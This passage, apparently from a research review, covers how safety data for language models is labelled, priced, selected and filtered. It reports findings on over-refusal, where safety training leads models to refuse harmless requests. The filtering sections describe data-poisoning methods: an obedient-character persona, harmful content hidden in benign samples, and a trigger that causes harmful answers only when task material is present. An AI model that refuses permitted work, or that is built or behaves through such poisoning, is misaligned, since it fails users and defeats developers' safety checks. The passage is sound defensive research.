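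In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish between causes of disagreement among safety raters. They fitted a simple set of rules to the labels of each rater in the DICES dataset, to find out which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although they had been told to judge only the chatbot's response. Better training would fix that. Others marked a response unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not specify whether changing the subject was acceptable, so it needed to be clarified.

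The third cause is a real difference in values. For example, when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters as a group judged the response unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less judged it safe. Clearer wording can resolve a case like this only by favoring one group's judgment. The researchers do not claim that education caused the difference, and their fitted rules only approximate how people decide.

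Developers usually combine the answers by majority vote, which treats all three causes of disagreement alike. If 62 of 123 raters call a response safe and 61 call it unsafe, the training label is "safe", just as it would be if all 123 had called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups judged some responses unsafe that the overall majority judged safe. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant report in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety annotations contradict one another and that the usual ways of combining them do not resolve the contradictions. If developers kept the vote shares, they could at least send close calls back to the people who wrote the policy.

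*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares safety labels from more than 100 crowd raters with those from trust-and-safety experts on 350 conversations, and finds systematic patterns in where the two groups differ. It recommends treating the expert label as one reading among several, not as the truth.

Written guidelines reduce disagreement between annotators. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's outputs before they had guidelines and about 3% afterwards, though practice may explain part of the drop. Guidelines also cannot cover harms that their writers fail to notice. In one output, a man named Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background flagged this as harmful, but a North African annotator did not.

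High agreement with researchers, such as the 88–92% in the BeaverTails project, shows that workers have learned the researchers' policy, not that the policy is right. Ji and colleagues set their target at 90% partly because a higher one could have built their own biases into the data, and they acknowledge that their workers came from similar cultural backgrounds.

### What the labels cost

The best-known estimate of spending on human data covers everything used after pre-training, from coding problems to medical questions, and does not separate out safety. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. The total was about 3.1 times the reported computing costs of training six leading models released that year, including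 GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

That ratio is rough, and two of its weaknesses probably make it too high. The revenues include work for any customer, while the computing costs cover only six models. The computing costs also count only the final training runs, leaving out experiments, research and the building of data centres. A third weakness lowers the ratio, because the revenues exclude any labelling that AI companies do with their own staff. The estimate is good evidence that human data is a major expense, but not that a typical developer spends three times as much on labels as on compute.

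Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. They attribute most of the growth to one company, Mercor, and do not expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to interpret as a rise in total spending, because Mercor's annualised revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million, which would be a modest addition to a total that includes about $870 million for Scale AI.

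Both of Zhu and Kang's case studies depend on the assumption that an expert-labelled item costs $100. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 items, which would cost $14 million at that price, 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute. A smaller model for database queries used 600 items, which would cost $60,000, and $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang point out that labelling would still cost more than compute at $10 an item. But they priced the MiniMax data as if people had labelled all of it, and data copied from another model's outputs would be far cheaper.

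Advertised pay shows the price of safety work more directly. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs computes daily, put the median for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents at $90 an hour on 5 December 2026, the same as for mathematics and science. Medians on individual platforms ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. Pay also varies with language, location and required experience. In July 2026, OpenTrain AI's *AI Safety Red Team Specialist* offered $24–35 an hour for intermediate-level testers fluent in Thai, while its *AI Safety Red Team Expert* offered $48–62 for experts fluent in Danish. Advertised rates may differ from what workers end up earning.

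At these rates, $100 is too much for a simple safety label. A two-minute judgement would cost about 30 cents in wages at $9.09 an hour, the top BeaverTails wage, and $3 at $90 an hour. With three judgements per response, labelling 1,000 responses would cost roughly $900 to $9,000, before the contractor's margin, inspection and rejected batches. A specialist's careful response to a question about pathogens could easily cost $100, so that figure is more realistic for demonstrations in technical fields.

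None of these sources gives the share of post-training spending that goes to safety. The closest substitute is safety's share of training. For the teacher model behind Beam, safety made up 1.6% of the supervised data and 5% of the weight in reinforcement learning. If spending followed these proportions and Zhu and Kang's ratio were right, safety data would cost between 5% and 16% as much as the final training run. Both assumptions are shaky. For example, a safety item may cost much more or less than an average one.

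Reusing labels that someone else has already paid for is an obvious way to save money. The online shop could download either Peking University dataset for free, but both have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which prohibits commercial use. The team would need permission or a different dataset before training its customer service assistant.

### The people who read the harmful material

Safety labelling can also harm the people who do it, because they have to read what the model should not write. BeaverTails' workers labelled full time, and more than half of the labels were "unsafe". The best-documented case of harm concerns workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's automated filters. Several of them reported mental illness. ICCR's *Exploitation of Data Workers* cites 2023 press reports that some earned as little as $1.32 an hour, and that average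 pay was between $1.46 and $3.74. OpenAI's contractor, Sama, received $12.50 an hour for their work, so a developer may pay several times the wage.

Later research describes similar problems elsewhere. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms* summarises a study of 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. The study found "constant exposure" to traumatic content without the required health protections, and severe effects, including suicidal thoughts. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, also lists low pay, unpaid work and mental trauma. These studies cover social media moderators as well as AI data labellers, so they do not measure how common such harm is in safety labelling alone.

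Companies dispute some of this. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, provides mental-health resources and pays at least the local minimum wage. The Peking University teams estimated that their workers' average pay was about 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum hourly wage.

Conditions in the United States can be poor too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and found median pay of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. For someone with the median 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours reduce the effective wage to about $13.60. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The sample is small and covers many kinds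 of data work, but the gap from the advertised $90 suggests that specialist red-teaming rates are a poor guide to what ordinary raters earn.

Poor working conditions also affect the labels. In the same survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a target time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. When nobody pays for training, workers are more likely to misunderstand instructions, which is the cheapest of Oesterling's three causes to fix.

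### Replacing human raters with judge models

A judge model can label a response in seconds without harming a person. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites protecting annotators as a reason to use models even where they represent some people's views imperfectly. Judge models also ease the inspection bottleneck that slowed the BeaverTails project.

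Language models can label about as accurately as crowdworkers, if accuracy means agreement with the researchers. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, GPT-4 agreed with researchers on 86.2% of items and crowdworkers did on 83.8%. Researchers and the project manager agreed on only 88.2%, so there was little room to do better. GPT-4 also agreed with crowdworkers on 82.3%, but this is weaker evidence because the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding and may have followed some of them.

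A developer who chooses a model as a safety judge is still choosing a safety policy. Oesterling's team had five models label BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of them. The team also told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and its labels changed accordingly. A judge whose policy differs from the developer's can miss most of the responses the developer considers unsafe. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught only 5% of unsafe responses, while a judge trained on that dataset's own labels reached 93% accuracy. Some of that gap exists because the second judge was trained and tested on labels from the same dataset, but the earlier BeaverTails tests had already shown that OpenAI's tool covered fewer kinds of harm.

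The judge that did best on those data learned from about 265,000 labelled pairs, so the human work had moved to an earlier stage, where labels paid for once can serve many later projects. Even a general-purpose judge that works from a written policy needs to be checked against human labels, and the results depend on how the developer combines them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models generally agree more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. It warns that this closer agreement may not mean better labels, because the vote can override a reasonable minority view. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, has a similar limitation. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed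 the smaller group rarely did. When human agreement was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed, so the paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. If the scales are comparable, the 0.24 for safety ratings is just above that minimum.

Models also have trouble with many of the same items as people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* found that disagreement among human annotators was by far the best predictor of disagreement between them and a model, and found no consistent bias against any demographic group. The savings are therefore largest on clear cases, and someone still has to decide what the policy should be for the hard ones.

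Suppose a developer needs labels for 10,000 responses. Three human judgements on each, at two minutes apiece, would take 1,000 hours and cost $90,000 at $90 an hour. If a judge model labels everything and people check a random 10%, the cost of human labour falls to $9,000. But the check would include only about 10 responses from a category that makes up 1% of the data, too few to tell whether the judge model misses a fifth of the harmful ones. Sampling more heavily from rare and disputed categories would cost more but make the check much more useful.

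## How many safety examples are needed, and which ones

A safety example can cost from a few cents to about $100, so the budget depends heavily on how many a developer needs. Published figures for the number needed range from about 100 to 60,000, largely because the studies started from different models and used different tests.

### What each extra batch adds

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 model that could follow instructions but had no safety alignment. They fine-tuned copies on 600 to 1,800 safety examples, then tested each copy on 2,000 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that looked harmful.

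| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Change for the last 200 examples | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | – | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | −0.90 points | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | −0.85 | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | −0.15 | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | −0.05 | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | −0.10 | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0 | 12.2% |

The first 1,000 examples produced 1.75 of the 2.05 points gained. Each later batch of 200 added at most 0.15 points, or three answers out of 2,000. Over-refusal rose from 57 requests in 500 to 61, which could easily be chance.

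This curve starts at 600 examples, so it misses the steepest part. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The attack success rate on disguised harmful requests was roughly 58% with no safety examples, 50.7% with 50, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. Every extra 100 examples cut the rate by about 18 percentage points between 50 and 250 examples, but by only about 0.3 points between 500 and 1,000.

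Both curves are nearly flat by 1,000 examples, but a model can still be unsafe after its curve flattens. Li's team took its 2,000 harmful test requests from the same dataset as the training examples. A model trained on the team's final set of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of those requests. On S-Eval, an outside test, it gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of plain harmful requests and 12.5% of disguised ones.

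More data can still help with unfamiliar requests, but it takes many more examples. When Li and colleagues went from 2,400 random examples in one public dataset to all 19,000, the rate of unsafe answers to S-Eval's disguised requests fell from 8.1% to 7.3% for the Llama model and from 13.4% to 8.8% for a Qwen model.

### Why one team needed 1,000 examples and another 60,000

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Equilibrate RLHF* that Qwen2-7B-Instruct needed at least 60,000 safety examples, mixed with about 260,000 general ones, to reach its best safety. With a better balance between kinds of harm, about 13,000 safety examples were enough for results they considered excellent.

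The starting model can't explain why these figures are so much higher than 1,000, because Tan's models had already been instruction-tuned and should have needed fewer safety examples. Pham and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models directly. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the base version of Llama 3 scored 1.80 after training with 100 random safety examples, while the instruction-tuned version scored 1.28 with only 50.

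The number of safety examples needed depends on the kind of harm. Tan and colleagues separate requests with harmful intent but no openly harmful content, such as a veiled insult, from requests that mention something harmful, such as a banned drug, without harmful intent. A third category combines both. Safety on the requests with harmful intent stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, while safety on those with harmful content kept improving up to 100,000.

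The researchers attribute this difference to missing knowledge. For example, a model can't reliably treat acetaminophen and acetomorphine differently, however willing it is to refuse, unless it knows that the first is a common painkiller and the second is heroin. Teaching such facts through refusals takes many examples. When the researchers instead let a trained model look up information and review its own answers, its safety score on these requests rose from 72.9% to 90.1%.

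The choice of test matters at least as much. Before any extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 95.4% of BeaverTails test requests, but to only 53.8% of 10,000 hard requests from the team's search app. After training on 20,000 safety items, the scores were 97.2% and 70.9%, and after 60,000 they were 99.3% and 77.6%. A developer who tested only on BeaverTails could reasonably have stopped at 20,000 items or fewer, unaware that the model still failed on more than a quarter of the hard requests.

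Li's team trained on safety examples in a separate stage, whereas Tan's team mixed them with general data, so 60,000 safety examples made up only about 19% of the total. Tan's team therefore gives its advice as ratios of safety data to general data. For the online shop's 10,000 dialogues, those ratios give roughly 480 to 800 safety examples, but the team didn't test them on so small a dataset.

Finally, the shop only needs to keep a model's safety alignment, which is easier than creating it, as Li's team did. *DataRx* tested this by adding one safety example for every 100 task items, or about 70 to 100 in all. Without them, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average attack success rate of 20.2% across seven tasks. With random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, the average was 7.5%.

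Using far more safety data than necessary can also make a model less capable. Llama's average score on Tan's general benchmarks was 67.3% before safety training, the same after training on 20,000 safety items, and 59.8% after training on 60,000. With a balanced set of 14,000, the score was 67.9%, and safety on the search-app requests rose to 90.2%. But that version also used a new training algorithm, so the balance of the data accounts for only part of the improvement.

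### Choosing examples without consulting the model

The simplest selection methods use only the examples themselves. Pham's behaviour-aware sampling sorts them into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The full method keeps only that type and draws equally from each category of harm. It requires running a classifier on every request and response, and using a language model to assign the categories.

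With 150 examples, this method gave an attack success rate of 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for random selection. Judging by the curve for random selection, a developer would need about 200 randomly chosen examples to do as well. Saving 50 examples is worthwhile if specialists write them, but hardly matters if a model does. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

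Li and colleagues select for variety using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often in safety prompts than in general ones. For feature j, the score is:

Score(j) = log[p_safe/(1 − p_safe)] − log[p_gen/(1 − p_gen)]

Here p_safe and p_gen are the shares of safety prompts and general prompts that activate the feature. If those shares are 10% and 1%, the score is about 2.4. A feature counts as safety-related if its score is positive. The method then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety-related features per word. Without dividing by length, it would select mostly long, disguised attacks, and the model would get worse at refusing short, plain requests.

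Each prompt takes about 11 milliseconds to process, so a pool of 19,000 takes less than four minutes. With 1,200 examples from one dataset, the method cut the rate of unsafe answers on one set of disguised attacks to 10.0%, from 19.7% with random selection. It doesn't need access to the model being trained, and examples chosen with a Llama model's features also worked well for Qwen. *DOG-DPO* (2026) similarly selects preference pairs that don't duplicate one another, and reports that training on 11.6% of the pairs gives results competitive with training on all of them.

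### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

An example teaches little if the model already refuses the request. DataRx therefore compares the safe answer in the dataset with the model's own answer. It first averages the model's internal states for 100 safe refusals and for 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points, C_r and C_c. For a request and answer with internal state h, the refusal score is:

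s = cos(h, C_r) − cos(h, C_c)

The method averages s over the model's layers and ranks each example by how much higher the dataset's answer scores than the model's own. If the dataset's answer scores 0.30 and the model's scores −0.10, the gap is 0.40 and the example ranks high. If the model already refuses and its answer scores 0.28, the gap is only 0.02. The developer has to generate one answer per candidate example and read the model's internal states, which requires an open-weight model or the provider's cooperation.

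The quality of the pool mattered more than the ranking. Adding random examples from BeaverTails raised Llama's average attack success rate from 20.2% to 59.2%, which is much worse than using no safety data. Choosing the BeaverTails examples with DataRx lowered the rate to 13.7%, but random examples from Aegis lowered it to 7.5%. Much of the improvement on BeaverTails also came simply from considering only refusals of harmful requests, as DataRx does. Pham's method, which has the same restriction, reached 27.9% on that dataset.

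Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, study a failure specific to reasoning models. Some of these models seem to recognise a harmful request and lean towards refusing it throughout their reasoning, but lose that tendency in the last few tokens before the answer. To measure the drop, they trained a classifier on 256 examples to estimate the probability of refusal from the model's internal state. An example's score is the highest probability during the reasoning minus the probability at the end, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7. Although the classifier is very small, scoring the examples requires the model to reason through every candidate request first.

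Yin and colleagues found that training on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a pool of 40,000 cut the attack success rate on a set of disguised attacks from 19% to 6% for one model and from 38% to 6% for another. Training on the whole pool cut the rates further, to 2% and 1%, but reduced general ability slightly more. They compared the selected examples with larger filtered sets but not with 700 random examples. Since a few hundred random examples often work well, it is unclear how much the selection helped.

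Difficulty can also determine the order of training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, worked with models whose safety behaviour had been removed, and with preference pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. They generated the model's own answer to each request, converted all three texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated a margin:

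m = cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

Pairs with a high margin count as easy. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, adding harder pairs gradually within each stage. With 75% of the data, this method matched or beat ordinary DPO trained on the full dataset for both models tested. With 50%, it did so for Llama but not for Qwen. The smaller sets were random samples from each level of difficulty, so the method needed less data because of the order of training, not because it selected better examples.

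Kumar and colleagues also found that a dataset's advertised size can overstate how many useful safety examples it contains. In the part of PKU-SafeRLHF they used, their judge model rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Of nearly 93,000 pairs in the two datasets, only about 11,000 had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

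*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) describes the method here that needs the most computation. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests and had three judge models label every answer, for a total of 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 2,388 of the requests sometimes harmfully and sometimes safely. Training it on the half of these that drew harmful answers most often, mixed with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, gave an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for a random half. However, it also refused 49% of harmless look-alikes in one test, compared with 30% for the random half.

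### How safety examples cause over-refusal

If the training data pairs every alarming request with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing anything that sounds alarming. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a house and then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

They trace much of the over-refusal to stock refusal sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied how the safety responses were written. When these responses began with a stock refusal and then explained the reason, the model answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. When they gave only the reason, it answered 71%. Dropping the stock refusal left harmful compliance at 2% on one test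 but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. So even 256 safety examples can cause serious over-refusal if they are badly written.

Useful responses without stock refusals can be hard to obtain. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 for safe, informative answers to harmful requests and got blanket refusals about 75% of the time. At that rate, the 800 answers they used would have taken roughly 3,200 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers alone left Mistral-7B about as unsafe as before, so removing refusals doesn't always work as well as it did for Kim and Kim.

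*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that a small set of safety examples greatly improved safety, while an excessive number led to exaggerated caution. Pham and colleagues also saw over-refusal rise as they added examples. But how many is too many depends on what else is in the training data. When Li and colleagues trained a model on safety data alone, 2,400 examples led it to refuse an average of 56% of the harmless requests in five outside tests. Replacing half of those examples with helpful answers and harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones cut that rate to 28%, while unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 4.4%.

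A developer can easily miss this problem. With 1,200 safety examples and no look-alikes, Li's own 500-request test showed over-refusal of only 12%, far below the rates on outside tests. Attack success rates don't measure over-refusal. A developer should therefore test the original and new models on both plain harmless requests and look-alikes, and treat a rise in refusals from the original to the new model as a warning sign. For the online shop, a look-alike might be a customer's question about what to do after someone stole a parcel or a password.

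A control run can show whether the safety data cause a model to refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues trained one copy of their 8-billion-parameter model on hard safety examples and another on the same number of ordinary harmless ones. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32.0% in the first copy but only to 4.7% in the second. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the safety examples lowered the refusal rate from 32.0% to 14.3%, still about three times the original rate.

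Small changes in the refusal rate are harder to detect. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so at a refusal rate of 12%, sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points either way. Counting stock phrases such as "I cannot" also misses answers that sound cooperative but withhold what the user asked for. Kim and Kim used a judge model to count such answers as refusals. The shop's staff could find them by reading a few dozen answers to real customers' questions.

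## Filtering the training data

Good safety examples may not make up for bad items elsewhere in the training data. The simplest filter is a moderation model, which labels text as harmful or acceptable.

### Rejecting openly harmful items

Suppose 50 of 10,000 training items are harmful, and a moderation model catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It misses 2 or 3 harmful items and discards about 199 harmless ones (2% of 9,950). About 80% of the rejected items are harmless, because harmless items are so much more common. If only 5 items were harmful, about 98% of the rejected items would be harmless.

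False alarms are more likely on harmless text that sounds alarming, such as a customer's report of a stolen card. A model needs such items to learn not to over-refuse, so removing them would do more harm than losing 2% of the data at random, which would hardly matter. The online shop's staff could check the 250 or so flagged items by hand in about four hours, at one a minute.

Real filters differ greatly in how much they catch. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless chat summaries mixed with 100 harmful items. They tried three kinds of harmful item, including examples that train the model to play an obedient character but contain nothing openly harmful. The table shows the attack success rates.

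| Defence | Openly harmful answers | Milder toxic conversations | Obedient character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| 100 added safety examples, no filter | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Each test used only 100 harmful requests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Llama Guard prevented nearly all the damage from openly harmful answers, which makes moderation a sensible first step. It did much worse on the obedient-character examples, and its results there varied widely between runs. Adding safety examples worked well on the two subtler kinds of data but hardly at all on the openly harmful answers.

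Moderation models are also little help in filtering ordinary data, which can weaken refusals by making a model more compliant in general. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, used Llama Guard to rank the harmless Dolly dataset and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the 1,000 items it rated least likely to be unsafe. The attack success rate was 66.75%, compared with 37.00% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random items. Llama Guard rates whether a text is harmful and does not predict how training on it will affect a model.

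### Scoring items by their effect on the model

Several methods try to answer that second question directly. SEAL, the most expensive of them, treats it as a two-level optimisation problem. Each item i gets a weight wᵢ, and the method looks for the weights that produce the safest model:

minimise L_safety(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner problem trains the model θ on the weighted items. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the trained model has low loss on a set of safety examples. Solving the outer problem exactly would require retraining the model after every adjustment. According to Zhang and colleagues, SEAL instead compares a model that learns both the task and safety with one that learns only the task. If an item's loss is 0.9 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, learning it conflicts with safety, so its weight should fall. Equal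 losses, such as 0.6 under both models, show no sign of conflict.

SEAL had mixed results in tests by the developers of competing methods. Hu and colleagues found that it left the attack success rate at 98% on the data with openly harmful answers. When Zhang's team used it to remove a fifth of 10,000 Alpaca items, the rate for a Llama 3.1 model fell from 61.75% to 42.50%. The team's other SEAL figures look unreliable, because in several settings the attack success rates are identical for the items SEAL ranked most and least risky.

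GradShield starts from a simple definition of an item's harmfulness, which is how much safer the model would be if training had left that item out:

harm(x) = safety(model trained without x) − safety(model trained with x)

Measuring this for 10,000 items would take 10,000 extra training runs, so GradShield estimates it from gradients:

score(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on item x, and g is the optimiser's rule for turning a gradient into an update. S measures how much more likely the model is to begin its response to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", than with "Sure". Training moves the parameters in the direction of −g(∇L(x)), so training on an item with a positive score would lower S. With a score of 50 and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step would lower S by about 0.005. The estimate is most accurate when the learning rate is small. One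 harmful request is enough to calculate ∇S, since scores based on a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average score from nine others.

With GradShield, the provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests it. If the model passes, the provider can release it without filtering the data. If it fails, the provider calculates these scores for every item and fits one or two bell curves to them. With one curve, the provider removes items more than two standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.3% of a normal distribution. With two, it sets the cut-off between the groups. It then retrains the model, tests it again and adjusts the cut-off if necessary. One round of filtering was enough when up to 30% of the data was harmful. At 50%, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two.

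Hu's team reports that scoring takes about as long as one pass through the training data, which adds 25% to a four-pass run, not counting retraining. A provider whose first model fails the safety test has to run four passes, the scoring and nearly four more passes, or about 2.25 times the original computation. If the data is clean, the only extra computation is the safety test. The method also needs a well-aligned model to begin with. When the researchers calculated scores with a model that had already learned from harmful data, the filter stopped working.

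DataShield looks at a model's internal states, written h, without calculating gradients. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and finds the direction v that separates the two kinds of answer:

v = average h(harmful answers) − average h(refusals)

It then scores each training item by how far the training answer lies beyond the model's own answer in that direction, after scaling v to length 1:

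score(x) = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

If the two answers have values of 1.4 and 0.2 along v, the item scores 1.2. This method is close to DataRx in reverse, since DataRx looks for safety examples that would make a model refuse more. To save time, DataShield uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt instead of generating the model's own answer. It reads the states from the layer where harmful answers and refusals are easiest to tell apart.

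The ranking separates the extremes well. Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 91.00% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly items and 2.00% after training on the 1,000 lowest, compared with 12.75% before any fine-tuning. High-scoring items tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, while low-scoring ones were mostly short classifications and facts taken from a passage. Some items in this supposedly harmless dataset were mildly harmful, including a high-scoring one that explained how to fake a fever to get out of school.

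Removing the riskiest 20% of a full dataset, which is closer to how a developer would use the method, helped much less. For Llama 3.1 trained on 10,000 Alpaca items, the attack success rate fell from 61.75% to 32.50%, still about three times the original model's 11.00%. For Llama 3 trained on Dolly, it fell only from 79.00% to 60.00%. This fits the evidence that general drift causes most of the damage, because training on the remaining 8,000 items still changes the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test a random 20% cut or measure how well the filtered models performed their task. If the filter removes mostly long, open-ended answers, a customer service assistant could lose the examples it most needs.

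The fourth method, SQSD, comes from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* and works with changes in the parameters. Its developers first train the original model on unsafe examples and record the overall change as a "danger" direction. They then train it on safety preferences to get a "safety" direction. For item z, they calculate the change ΔW that a single training step would cause in each part m of the model, and add up:

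score(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ(z), dangerₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ(z), safetyₘ)]

The cosine ignores the size of each change, which matters because scores based on unscaled updates were biased towards items with short responses.

The researchers also followed a Qwen3-8B model as it trained on 5,000 Dolly items. The model moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even though movement in the danger direction had slowed. A developer who tests a model only early in training could easily miss the later drop.

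To test SQSD, the researchers took five groups of 1,000 items, ranked from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate model on each. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the attack success rates were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings, while no rival method produced this pattern in more than one of six. But using an existing reward model to rate each item's safety was much simpler and worked nearly as well. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.76 percentage points for the reward model and 49.86 for SQSD.

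The methods also need very different amounts of reference data and computation.

| Method | Reference data | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A large safety dataset | 40 hours on two GPUs for 10,000 items |
| GradShield | One harmful request, plus a safety test | About one training pass, then retraining |
| DataShield | 100 harmful requests, each with two answers | Half an hour on one GPU for 10,000 items |
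| SQSD | 3,000 unsafe examples and 10,000 preference pairs | Two reference training runs, then a gradient for each item |

Zhang's team measured the times for SEAL and DataShield on graphics processors (GPUs) with 48 gigabytes of memory. LARF, another method based on internal states, took only ten minutes. It was usually second best in the team's study, but in the SQSD experiments its rankings were good for some models and useless for Llama 2. No filter has yet proved reliable across models and independent tests.

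### Harmful content inside harmless items

All these methods score each item as a whole, so they can struggle with a small amount of harmful material inside an otherwise useful example. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two moderation models blocked far fewer harmful items when the researchers hid them this way.

The defence that An and colleagues propose works on individual tokens. It compares two reference models, one well aligned and one that the developer has deliberately made unsafe by training it on toxic data. If both give the next token a similar probability, the token is probably harmless. If the unsafe model finds it much more likely, the method largely stops the new model from learning it. With the settings used in the experiments, the method multiplies the usual training update by approximately:

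weight = min(1, 2p_aligned / (p_aligned + p_unsafe))

When both models give a token a probability of 0.3, the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. When the aligned model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.49, the weight is 0.04.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat and mathematics problems with hidden harmful content, this reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.3%, while accuracy on the mathematics task fell from 40.6% to 38.1%. Restricting changes to the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues proposed, reduced the rate only to 20.3%, probably because the harmful part can appear anywhere in the response. The new method was less effective when the harmful content was hidden in chat summaries, where the rate was still 48.7% for Llama and 75.4% for a Gemma model. The method also depends on the unsafe model having learned the relevant kinds of harm.

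A harder version of the attack makes the model behave harmfully only when a request also contains ordinary task material. Under normal training, the Llama model answered 1.8% of plain harmful requests but 85.5% of those that included task material. The token-level defence lowered the 85.5% to 26.3%. A model like this could pass GradShield's first safety test, and the provider would then never score the data. Hu and colleagues say their claims don't cover such attacks.

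### Removing dangerous knowledge before a model learns it

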